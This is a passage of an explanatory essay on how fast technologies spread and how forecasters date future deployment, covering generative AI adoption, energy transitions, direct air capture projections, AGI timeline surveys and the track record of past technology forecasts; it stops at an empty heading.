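OpenAI brought generative AI to a mass public with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives Microsoft's figure for the second quarter as 18.8%, or about a billion people. Generative AI took about three and a half years to reach this share of working-age people, while mobile phones took about 23 years from their first sale to reach a similar level of 18 subscriptions per hundred people.

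These estimates count anyone who used such a product during the period, however briefly. Microsoft bases them on activity recorded by its own software and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

Generative AI's fast spread depended on equipment that people already had. Anyone with a phone or computer and an internet connection could start using ChatGPT at once, and the basic version was free. Companies had to build computing capacity to run the models, but users had nothing to install. The spread also relied on older research. Most of these systems use the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017, and neural networks date from the 1950s. Counting from 2017, generative AI took nine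 years to reach its present share.

Technologies spread less where people lack the equipment to use them. ITU estimates that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Microsoft puts generative AI use in early 2026 at 27.5% in the richer Global North and 15.4% in the poorer Global South. Dividing these AI shares by internet access in each group gives about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South. The comparison is rough because the internet figures, unlike the AI figures, cover all ages, but it suggests that access accounts for a large part of the difference in AI use.

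Microsoft describes the gap between the two groups as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But the northern share stayed at about 1.8 times the southern one.

Language also seems to matter. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan. Microsoft links this to models becoming much better at Korean and Japanese. The timing fits this explanation, although Japan was also introducing national AI policies in the same period.

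The share of working-age people worldwide who use generative AI has recently grown by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a quarter. At that rate it would reach half between 2031 and 2034, nine to twelve years after ChatGPT's release. Growth could speed up as the products improve, or slow down as people without an internet connection make up more of the remaining non-users. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

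### The dispute over fast energy transitions

Researchers have argued about the speed of technological change most in the field of energy. In *How long will it take?* (2016), Benjamin Sovacool challenged the mainstream view that a change of energy source takes many decades. His working paper *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016) presents ten cases that took 1 to 16 years, measured in nine of them as the time a technology took to grow from 1% to 25% of its market. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied that each case was fast for reasons that would not apply to a new technology spreading across the world.

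| Case | Years | Why it was fast, according to Grubler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible-fuel cars, Brazil | 1 | Replaced ordinary cars; the figure counts sales |
| Oil, Kuwait | 2 | Tiny market |
| Bottled-gas stoves, Indonesia | 3 | Replaced kerosene stoves; the state gave them away |
| Combined heat and power, Denmark | 3 | Small market; heating pipes already in place |
| Efficient lighting components, Sweden | 7 | Direct replacement; saved money |
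| Improved cookstoves, China | 8 | Direct replacement; cleaner air |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 10 | Small market; convenient for households |
| Nuclear electricity, France | 11 | Well-coordinated state policy |
| End of coal power, Ontario | 11 | Small market |
| Air conditioning, United States | 16 | Obvious benefit to the user |

French nuclear power is the most impressive of these cases, because reactors are large, expensive and complicated. In 1974, after the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge building programme. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 4% in 1970 to 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. Grubler, quoted by Sovacool, credits centralised decisions, stable regulation, standard designs and a nationalised utility with its own engineers. France still fell far short of its plan for 80 plants by 1985, and had built only 56 reactors by 1989.

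France also began with a technology that already worked. American utilities had been running commercial reactors for more than a decade, and the French programme used an American design under licence. Gross and colleagues counted from the first prototype in 1941 and found that France took 39 years. Sovacool accepts that the result depends on the starting date. He lists several defensible dates for France between 1938 and 1974, and says that Brazil's flexible-fuel cars took anywhere from one year to more than eight decades.

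To correct for Sovacool's lower threshold, Grubler and colleagues left out Brazil and Kuwait and doubled the other durations. This gave 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for earlier transitions in western Europe. Under the logistic formula, the durations should be increased by only about a third, which gives about 4 to 21 years. Sovacool's cases are still much faster than the earlier transitions, so thresholds alone cannot explain the difference.

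The better objection is that each count starts when the technology reaches 1% of a national market, usually after decades of development elsewhere. A country that adopts late can buy a finished product, but the world as a whole cannot skip the development, because some country has to go first.

Grubler and colleagues also argue that small markets change faster than large ones. Kuwait fits this pattern, but the Chinese and Indonesian stove programmes, which together reached about 800 million people, do not. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* adds the example of Britain, a large economy where natural gas went from 1% of energy use in 1969 to 18% ten years later. It argues that worldwide averages exaggerate how long a change takes, because they combine early countries that have already finished with late ones that have barely begun. That is a fair criticism of using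 world averages to predict what one country can do, but a forecast of planet-wide deployment has to include the late countries.

Sovacool concludes that both sides are partly right. His cases are good evidence that governments can spread a finished technology through a country in about a decade, but they provide little evidence about how long it takes to develop one.

### The conditions that recur

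The cases share only some features. In the table, a ready substitute is a product that replaces something people already use without much else changing.

| Case | Small units | Existing infrastructure | Ready substitute | Immediate benefit to the user | State purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, especially for older people | Yes |
| Smallpox vaccination | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, near an outbreak | Yes |
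| Mobile phones | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Generative AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Indonesian gas stoves | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French nuclear power | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |

Every case relied on some existing infrastructure. Reactors fed an existing grid, vaccines went to existing clinics, and mobile networks connected their customers to the fixed telephone system. Mobile phones relied least on existing infrastructure, since operators had to put up masts everywhere, and they took the longest to take off of any consumer product in the table.

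Every case also had a buyer with a strong reason to act. Users wanted the product for themselves, as with phones and chatbots, or a government paid for it. In France, government spending made up for the lack of a direct benefit to households, whose electricity was the same whether it came from oil or uranium.

The Indonesian government gave each household a stove and a first cylinder of gas while cutting the subsidy on kerosene, and the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million in about three years. Grubler and colleagues noted in 2016 that India had tried many times to change household fuels without comparable success. That year India began a large programme of subsidised gas connections, which reached about 80 million poor households by 2019. Many of them bought few refills, so gas use grew more slowly than access to it.

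Inventions seem to spread faster when they cost less and promise more profit. Grubler and colleagues describe two older studies of industrial inventions, by Edwin Mansfield and Stephen Davies, in which going from 10% to 90% of adopters took from 2 years for tin cans in American brewing to 52 years for a device in British textile mills. The size of the investment and its expected profitability explained most of the variation. In Mansfield's sample, an invention that cost twice as much up front had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

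A technology spreads more easily if it is a ready substitute for an existing one, but this is not essential. COVID-19 vaccines replaced no earlier product, and in much of Africa the mobile phone was the first telephone a family had owned. The mRNA vaccines are also an exception to the rule that technologies that spread quickly are already mature, because no regulator had authorised an mRNA vaccine before. They are the best precedent for a new technology going straight into worldwide use, although their rapid spread depended on a pandemic, advance payment by governments and a product that a nurse can give in a few minutes.

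French nuclear power is the main exception to the advantage of small units. Bento found that rich countries built only 41 reactors during nuclear power's formative phase, about a tenth of the number of coal or gas plants built at the same stage, before moving to much larger designs. He suggests they were trying to skip the period of experimentation, and cites Grubler's finding that this had an important effect on costs in France.

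## How do forecasters arrive at a date?

Forecasters have six main ways to estimate the year of a future deployment. They can extend a trend, work out when a falling cost will reach some threshold, borrow a growth rate from an older technology, add up the factories and workers required, work backwards from a target, or ask experts. Many published forecasts mix several of these. Forecasts for the same technology can differ by decades because every method requires the forecaster to assume at least one number that nobody can measure yet.

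To compare them, suppose several companies sell a container-sized unit that uses solar power to turn seawater into drinking water. At the end of 2026, customers are running 1,000 of these units, the number has grown by 50% a year for four years, and each unit costs $500,000. A forecaster has to predict when a million will be in use, enough to supply dry coasts on every continent. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings.

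### Extending a trend

The simplest method uses only the recent growth rate. At 50% a year, a thousandfold increase takes 17 years, so the millionth water machine would arrive in 2044. This assumes that growth stays at 50% for about four times as long as anyone has observed it.

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, so many forecasters fit an S-curve instead. Software adjusts the growth constant, the ceiling and the midpoint until the curve passes as close as possible to the yearly counts. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this describes completed growth so well and predicts unfinished growth so poorly. The logistic curve follows from a rule for how fast the number in use, $N$, rises at any moment:

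$$\frac{dN}{dt} = b\,N\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

The bracket slows growth as $N$ approaches the ceiling $K$. When $N$ is 1% of $K$, the bracket equals 0.99, and if the ceiling is really twice as high, it equals 0.995. With a growth constant $b$ of 0.4, the growth rate is 0.396 in the first case and 0.398 in the second, a difference that one good or bad year for sales would hide. Early data therefore give a fairly good estimate of the growth constant but barely narrow the range of possible ceilings.

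Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Even perfect data from before the slowdown would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. Something like this could happen with a real product if its first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, since the early counts contain only enthusiasts.

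Fitted curves also tend to put the midpoint too close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, until the real midpoint arrived. Forecasters can avoid this error by waiting, but according to *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting with neural networks, early fits are too uncertain to be useful and late ones are reliable only after most of the development has happened.

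With a ceiling of 5 million, the forecast date for the millionth water machine is 2044, the same as with simple compounding. With a ceiling of 1.2 million, the date moves to 2048, because growth has nearly stopped by the time the millionth machine arrives. If the ceiling is 900,000, the number of machines never reaches a million. Forecasters cannot distinguish these cases from four years of sales data.

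In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues show how much the choice of curve matters. They used data up to 2015 to project the share of the world's electricity that wind and solar would generate in 2023.

| Projection from data up to 2015 | Onshore wind, 2023 | Solar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
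| Their own model, PROLONG (median) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| What happened | 7% | 5.3% |

For solar power, the two standard curves differ eightfold after only eight years. Jakhmola and colleagues blame part of the problem on growth that comes in pulses. A country's installations slow down, then speed up again when the government changes a subsidy or a planning rule, so a forecaster who fits a curve during the lull mistakes it for saturation.

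Their model makes up for the missing data by using countries that are further ahead. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries, with each country starting at a different time, and trained a machine-learning program on how growth in the early countries related to growth worldwide. They then gave it the real national figures. This works for wind and solar because places such as Denmark have used them for decades. No country is far enough ahead with the water machine for the method to work there.

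### Following the cost down

A forecaster who doubts that growth will simply continue may prefer to ask what would cause it, and a falling price is the usual candidate. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. Researchers have since found similar regularities for many manufactured goods. The experience curve is

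$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-b}$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $x$ is the number made so far and $C(x)$ is the cost of the latest one. The exponent $b$ has nothing to do with the growth constant of the S-curve. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so for a 20% fall per doubling $2^{-b}$ must equal 0.8, which makes $b$ about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The thousandth costs about $108 and the millionth about $12.

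The formula doesn't include time, so a forecaster has to assume how fast production will grow. The forecaster first uses past costs to estimate the percentage fall with each doubling of cumulative production, then picks the price at which the product will sell without help and counts the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose the water machine beats a conventional desalination plant once it costs $100,000, a fifth of today's cost. Reaching that price takes 7.2 doublings, which means making about 148,000 machines in total, compared with 1,000 so far. Companies would reach that total in 2039 if cumulative production grows by 50% a year, or in 2054 if it grows by 20%.

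A small error in the percentage matters a great deal because it compounds with each doubling. If each doubling cuts the cost by 15%, reducing the cost to a fifth requires about 957,000 machines, more than six times the earlier figure. Even with 50% growth, the date moves from 2039 to 2043.

Somebody also has to buy the machines while they are still expensive. On the 20% curve, customers spend about $21 billion on the first 148,000 machines, roughly $6 billion more than those machines would cost at $100,000 each. On the 15% curve, the extra is about $29 billion. Production grows only if people buy, but most people will buy only after the price has fallen. Forecasters usually get around this problem by assuming that production will grow, which also assumes that a government or a group of rich customers will pay the extra.

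Even if all this goes to plan, the machine will not become competitive until 2039. By then 148,000 will be in use, and the other 850,000 will still need buyers.

### Borrowing a growth rate

A forecaster using a reference class takes the past growth rate of similar technologies and applies it to the new technology, starting from its present size. That rate already reflects who pays for such technologies, so the forecaster does not have to work that out.

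In *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, Edwards, Thomas and colleagues (2024) applied the method to direct air capture, in which machines use chemicals to take carbon dioxide (CO₂) out of the air for storage underground. They used historical growth records and early signs of adoption to draw a range of growth paths, then fed these into a computer model of the world's energy system and economy that had to limit warming to 1.5 °C by the end of the century. In the model, direct air capture removes up to 4.9 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year by mid-century if it grows like solar power, but only 0.2 billion if it grows like natural gas pipelines. The world emits more than 40 billion tonnes a year, so the choice of analogue determines whether the forecast removal is large enough to matter for the climate.

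The choice of analogue also affects how much fossil fuel is burned in the model. With the slow analogues, less CO₂ is removed, so emissions have to fall further to compensate. Power stations that burn fossil fuels without capturing the CO₂ therefore generate 44% less electricity in 2050 than with the fast analogues. Choosing solar power as the analogue thus allows more coal and gas in the model.

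There is no formula for how alike two technologies are. The website of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which took part in the study, carries a different abstract that seems to come from an earlier draft. In it, Edwards and colleagues describe solar power as one of the "less similar" analogues, suited to an emergency programme, and conclude that direct air capture generally stays below a billion tonnes a year in 2050. The published version gives the solar case as the upper end of the range, without that label. Solar panels are small and mass-produced by the million, while many designs for direct air capture look more like chemical plants, so the website's abstract seems to me more informative because it includes the label.

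In *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*, Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026) started with the capacity that developers plan to have running in 2030, on average 8.8 million tonnes a year, and modelled its growth at the pace of one of three older technologies. They drew the eventual demand at random between zero and 5.1 billion tonnes, and ran the calculation a thousand times for each case.

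| Analogue | Growth a year | Median capture in 2050 | Simple compounding from 8.8 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 3.8% | about 20 million tonnes | 19 million |
| Ammonia factories | 11% | about 70 million tonnes | 71 million |
| Wind power | 20% | about 250 million tonnes | 337 million |

The last column shows ordinary compound growth over twenty years, which nearly matches the model in two of the three cases. The starting capacity and the growth rate therefore largely determine the result, and the ceiling matters only for the fastest analogue. Zurbriggen and colleagues found the same when they changed one input at a time. Starting with ten times the capacity in 2030 raised the 2050 median by more than 600%, while firmer long-term demand raised it by 5% or less.

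The starting capacity is more doubtful than the growth rates, which are cautious but apply only after 2030. Plants captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, so reaching 8.8 million in 2030 would require almost 900-fold growth in six years. Even the lowest starting value in the model, 4.8 million tonnes, would require a 480-fold increase.

If the water machine grew at wind power's rate of 20% a year, it would reach planet-wide deployment in 2064. At ammonia's 11% the date would be 2093, and at liquefied natural gas's 3.8% it would be 2212. Mobile phones, which doubled in number every 1.6 years in the 1990s, give an optimistic date of 2042, but they kept up that pace for about ten years and the machine would need to do so for sixteen.

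### Adding up the factories

Engineers often distrust analogies and instead start by listing what each unit needs. They estimate how many units a factory can make and how long the factory takes to build, and check whether there are enough workers, materials and electricity. They then base the date on whichever of these is scarcest.

Suppose companies start building five water-machine factories every year from 2027. Each takes three years to build and then makes 5,000 machines a year. The first five open in 2030 and make 25,000 machines that year, ten factories make 50,000 the next year, and output keeps rising by 25,000 a year. The total number of machines made passes a million in 2038.

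The date changes if any input changes. If factories take five years to build, it becomes 2040. If companies abandon half of the factories they plan, it becomes 2042. Labour can matter as much as construction. A crew of six that takes a month to install one machine can install twelve a year, so the 225,000 machines made in 2038 would need almost 19,000 crews, or about 112,000 people. With only 10,000 crews, the millionth machine would start work in 2040. Estimates of how quickly robots could build more robots use the same arithmetic, with part of each year's output put to work in the factories.

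Money can also be the limiting factor. Hanna, Abdulla and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency deployment of direct air capture*, modelled a wartime-style crash programme. They set yearly funding at 1.2% to 1.9% of world economic output, worked out how many plants it would buy as costs fell with experience, and arrived at 2.2 to 2.3 billion tonnes of CO₂ captured a year in 2050. That is about nine times the median that Zurbriggen and colleagues got from wind power's growth rate. Hanna and colleagues assumed that governments would decide to fund the programme, while forecasts based on historical growth rates make no such assumption.

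Some build-ups count only resources and produce no date. *The Potential and Cost of Carbon Dioxide Removal Using Direct Air Capture* estimates that the United States has enough suitable land and underground storage to capture 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with wind power, or 6.8 billion with solar. These figures assume that developers use every suitable site, and the paper warns against reading them as expected deployment.

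### Working backwards from a target

If the target is a million water machines by 2040, backcasting shows that companies would have to increase the number in use by 64% every year for fourteen years. A forecaster can then compare that rate with the 50% growth of recent years, or with wind power's 20%.

Zurbriggen and colleagues note that many companies in the industry aim to capture a billion tonnes of CO₂ a year by 2050, 100,000 times the amount captured in 2024. Reaching that target would require 56% growth a year for 26 years. Wind power grew about 20% a year in its phase of fast growth.

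The International Energy Agency's net-zero pathway is the best-known backcast in energy. Backcasting is most useful alongside an independent forecast. More than 130 countries agreed at the 2023 United Nations climate summit, COP28, to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues calculated that to meet this pledge, wind power would have to grow 1.4 to 3 times as fast as it recently has in the major economies, and solar power 2 to 5 times as fast. The pledge lies near the 95th percentile of their projections, so by their model it has roughly a one in twenty chance of being met.

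Companies' targets start to look like a forecast when someone adds them up. In *Chapter 3 Technical Annex*, part of a report on carbon removal, Nemet, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected the public ambitions of companies in the field. Of the 120 companies they examined, 32 gave both an amount and a year between 2030 and 2050. To calculate the total, they assumed that each company meets its target on time and keeps removing that amount afterwards. They left out one ambition of 10 billion tonnes because it may have been a goal for the whole industry. Adding up targets this way is a reasonable measure of ambition, but the total rises smoothly towards 2050, as a projection would.

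### Asking experts

When there is no trend to extend and no obvious analogue, forecasters ask experts in the field. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coordinator sends each expert the same questions and collects the answers anonymously, so that nobody defers to the most senior expert. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and invites them to revise. Those who stay far from the median explain why, and the others read their reasons in the next round. After two to four rounds, the coordinator reports the final median.

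The experts' answers usually move closer together. That may be because they have learned from each other or because they feel uncomfortable far from the group, and the final figures look the same either way. The method also assumes that the experts' errors differ enough to cancel out, which is doubtful when all of them work in the field they are forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a large panel on artificial intelligence without Delphi rounds. Its members answer new questions every month or so and occasionally answer old ones again. They include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who scored in the top 2% in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

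In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert put the chance of such a system before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does arrive, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

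These are dates for a capability. The definition requires that the system be on sale but sets no minimum number of users. It allows a system that costs five times as much as the workers it outperforms, which few employers would buy. The year 2050 therefore marks market introduction in the stages of adoption.

Gross and colleagues found that wide use typically came 18 years after that point, which would put it in 2068. At the pace of generative AI, it would come around 2054. Generative AI is the more similar precedent, but trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising an office around one. The panel covered AI adoption in a separate round of questions.

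The answers may also become outdated quickly. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours.

### Three dates for one machine

Three of the methods put a year on the millionth water machine.

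| Method | Main input | Millionth machine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering build-up | Five new factories started every year | 2038 |
| Trend | 50% growth a year continues | 2044 |
| Reference class: wind power | 20% growth a year | 2064 |
| Reference class: ammonia | 11% growth a year | 2093 |
| Reference class: liquefied natural gas | 3.8% growth a year | 2212 |

The factory plan and the fastest of the three analogues give dates 26 years apart. The forecasters all agree about the machine as it stands today but disagree about how long unusually fast growth can last. A forecaster who expects five more years of growth at 50%, followed by wind power's 20%, gets 2058.

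Converting every forecast into a growth rate makes such disagreements easier to judge. The factory plan calls for only five buildings a year, but it has companies making 25,000 machines in 2030, and they added only about 330 in 2026. The number in use would have to more than double every year until then. There may be good reasons to expect that, such as a large government order, but the forecaster should state them.

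### How the "if" disappears

The build-up date holds only if buyers want and can pay for every machine the factories make. Experience curves also depend on demand, because costs fall only while people keep buying. Backcasts are more strongly conditional, because the analyst assumes from the start that the world meets the target. Dates from reference classes of successful technologies apply only if the new technology also succeeds. A trend holds only if whatever caused the growth continues, although it seems to have no condition attached. Experts can give conditional or unconditional dates, depending on how the survey words the question.

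Researchers usually state the condition. Zurbriggen and colleagues call their study a what-if experiment and warn that its results are illustrative. The condition becomes less prominent as other people repeat the number. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research shows how important a new climate technology could be*, a university announcement of the study by Edwards and colleagues, opens with the removal of nearly five billion tonnes by mid-century and puts the "if" at the end of the sentence. The 0.2 billion figure comes a paragraph later. The announcement is accurate, but a journalist with room for one number will probably use the first.

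Survey results can lose their meaning in the same way. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the AI panel, it asked members to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. These quantities differ, since a member could be certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect a third of the panel to say that it did. After readers objected, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

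A heading on AGI in the institute's summary gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the text below it makes clear that 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it would then arrive by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. By the same rough arithmetic, the chance reaches 50% around 2057.

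## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers who scored old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted as success. A forecaster can be wrong about whether anyone will ever build a technology, when it will first work, or when people will use it widely. The highest rates come from studies that checked only whether the technology existed by the target year, and the lowest comes from a study that required forecasters to get the date roughly right ten to twenty years ahead.

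### The collections that researchers have scored

One early set of forecasts has never been properly scored. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a Delphi survey for RAND in which 82 experts considered advances in medicine, space travel, artificial intelligence and weather control. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), also written for RAND, lists some of the survey's hits and misses but does not count them.

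The best-documented series of forecasts comes from Japan. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked a thousand or more experts when each of several hundred developments will happen, and has taken the median answer as the forecast. Later panels mark each topic as fully realised, partly realised or unrealised. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), contains detailed scores for the first two surveys. The research institute 未来工学研究所 carried out the newest scoring and described it in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023).

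In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute in the United States, listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the list. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports how ten senior US Army scientists assessed predictions about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examines forecasts from government documents and other sources.

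Kott and Perconti also describe two smaller records. In 1981 Parente and Anderson-Parente collected predictions about mental health care and checked them thirty years later. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, checks its own forecasts every year.

| Forecasts | Scored by | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations listed in 1967 | Albright | 33 | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
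| 588 topics from Japan's 1971 survey | NISTEP | Up to 25 | Came true by 1996 | 26% fully, 64% at least partly |
| 549 topics from Japan's 1977 survey | NISTEP | Up to 19 | Came true by 1996 | 21% fully, 63% at least partly |
| 1,596 topics from Japan's surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001 | 未来工学研究所 | About 20 to 30 | Came true by about 2022 | About 70% at least partly |
| 81 military technologies | Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Tested system, product on sale or experimental use, in any advanced country | 76% on average |
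| 18 predictions about mental health care | Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Event happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Dated technology events | Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Dated technology events | Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Year of 30% adoption in industrialised countries | TechCast | 10 | – | Average miss of three years or less |

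### Whether anyone would build it

Kahn and Wiener considered all hundred innovations very likely, yet Albright's panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Among the misses, the economist John Kay mentions cities lit by artificial moons, control of the weather and colonies under the sea, none of which exists on any useful scale. The RAND experts made similar mistakes. Bauman notes that nobody can yet control ageing, and that one panellist expected armies to lift enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the other experts did not reject the idea outright.

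Experts have been better at recognising what will not happen. Japan's 1971 survey covered 644 topics, and for 72 of them at least 30% of respondents said the topic would never be realised. By 1996, 81% of those 72 were still unrealised, compared with 42% of all topics. The 1977 survey had only 20 such topics, of which 90% remained unrealised, compared with 47% overall. A sizeable minority answering "never" was therefore a useful warning, which a median forecast date does not show.

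Forecasts about computing and communication have been more accurate than most others. Albright found that about 80% of them were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not tell why from their data. In the 1971 Japanese survey, 65% of information topics had at least partly come true by 1996, compared with 25% of energy topics and 25% of traffic and transport topics. The experts' forecasts six years after that survey were no better on energy (24%) and somewhat better on transport (40%).

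Albright attributes the better record of computing forecasts to a trend that was already reliable in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming more powerful and cheaper. Forecasts of physical technologies have occasionally been as accurate. In the 1977 survey, 17 of the 18 space topics had at least partly come true, which NISTEP links to governments running space programmes as national policy. Still, forecasts of new energy systems or new kinds of vehicle will probably be less accurate than those for computing.

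### When it first worked

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded 14% of the time. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2015, the event had to happen between the middle of 2010 and the middle of 2019. Fye and colleagues removed the few forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead, according to Kott and Perconti, so the 14% applies almost exactly to the ten-to-twenty-year range.

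That rate is low even compared with uninformed guessing. If an event is equally likely to happen at any time between the forecast date and twice the horizon, an uninformed guess would succeed 30% of the time, because the permitted window covers 30% of that period. The actual rate is probably lower because many of the events had not happened at all.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters who extended measured trends predicted timing more accurately, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

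### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This is weaker evidence of balance than it sounds, because the comparison presumably left out events that never happened, which have no date to compare with the forecast. All forecasts of those events were too early.

The Japanese scores include forecasts that failed, because NISTEP sorted the topics by the year the experts had predicted and recorded how many had come true by 1996.

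| Predicted date | 1971 survey: topics | Fully true | At least partly true | 1977 survey: topics | Fully true | At least partly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% | – | – | – |
| 1981–85 | 212 | 37% | 76% | 15 | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–90 | 244 | 20% | 59% | 217 | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–95 | 75 | 9% | 35% | 239 | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% | 130 | 7% | 30% |
| After 2000 | 37 | 3% | 22% | 55 | 2% | 18% |

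If the experts had no bias, about half of the topics would have come true by their median date. The topics due between 1991 and 1995 are the best test, because their dates had only just passed when the panels scored them. Of the 314 such topics in the two surveys, about half had at least partly come true by 1996, but only about 14% had fully come true. The experts' dates therefore look nearly unbiased if partial success counts, but much too early if only full success does. Even eleven or more years after their dates, only 38% of the 241 topics due by 1985 in the 1971 survey had fully come true.

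Some forecast dates moved later with each new survey. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) compares four surveys' forecasts for a way to stop cancers from spreading through the body. Experts surveyed in 1977 expected it in 1993; those surveyed in 1982 expected it in 1999 or 2003; in 1987, 2002 or 2005; and in 1992, 2007 or 2011. Two dates appear where experts in two fields answered separately. The expected date was always 15 to 21 years away. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected a suitable drug to be developed in 2023 and to come into general use in 2032.

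Other forecasts gave dates that were too late. Shortly before February 1997, Japanese experts predicted that scientists would clone livestock from adult cells in 2015. That February, a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep. Yokoo attributes the error to using the median forecast, which hides the views of the few people who foresee a breakthrough. She also reports that about twenty years after each survey, 20% to 30% of the developments predicted for later dates had already happened at least in part. In the 1992 survey, most of these early developments were in biology and medicine.

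Cost forecasts have also tended to be too pessimistic. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues checked two kinds of forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019, expert estimates and simple extrapolations of past costs. The extrapolations came closer, but both underestimated progress for nearly every technology. Forecasters who underestimate how fast costs will fall will usually also predict that wide use will come later than it does.

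Recent forecasts about AI have been wrong in the same way. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, according to a 2025 review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, superforecasters gave AI an average chance of 2.3% of matching a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That forecast looked only three years ahead and concerned what a system could do, not how many people would use it.

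### When people used it widely

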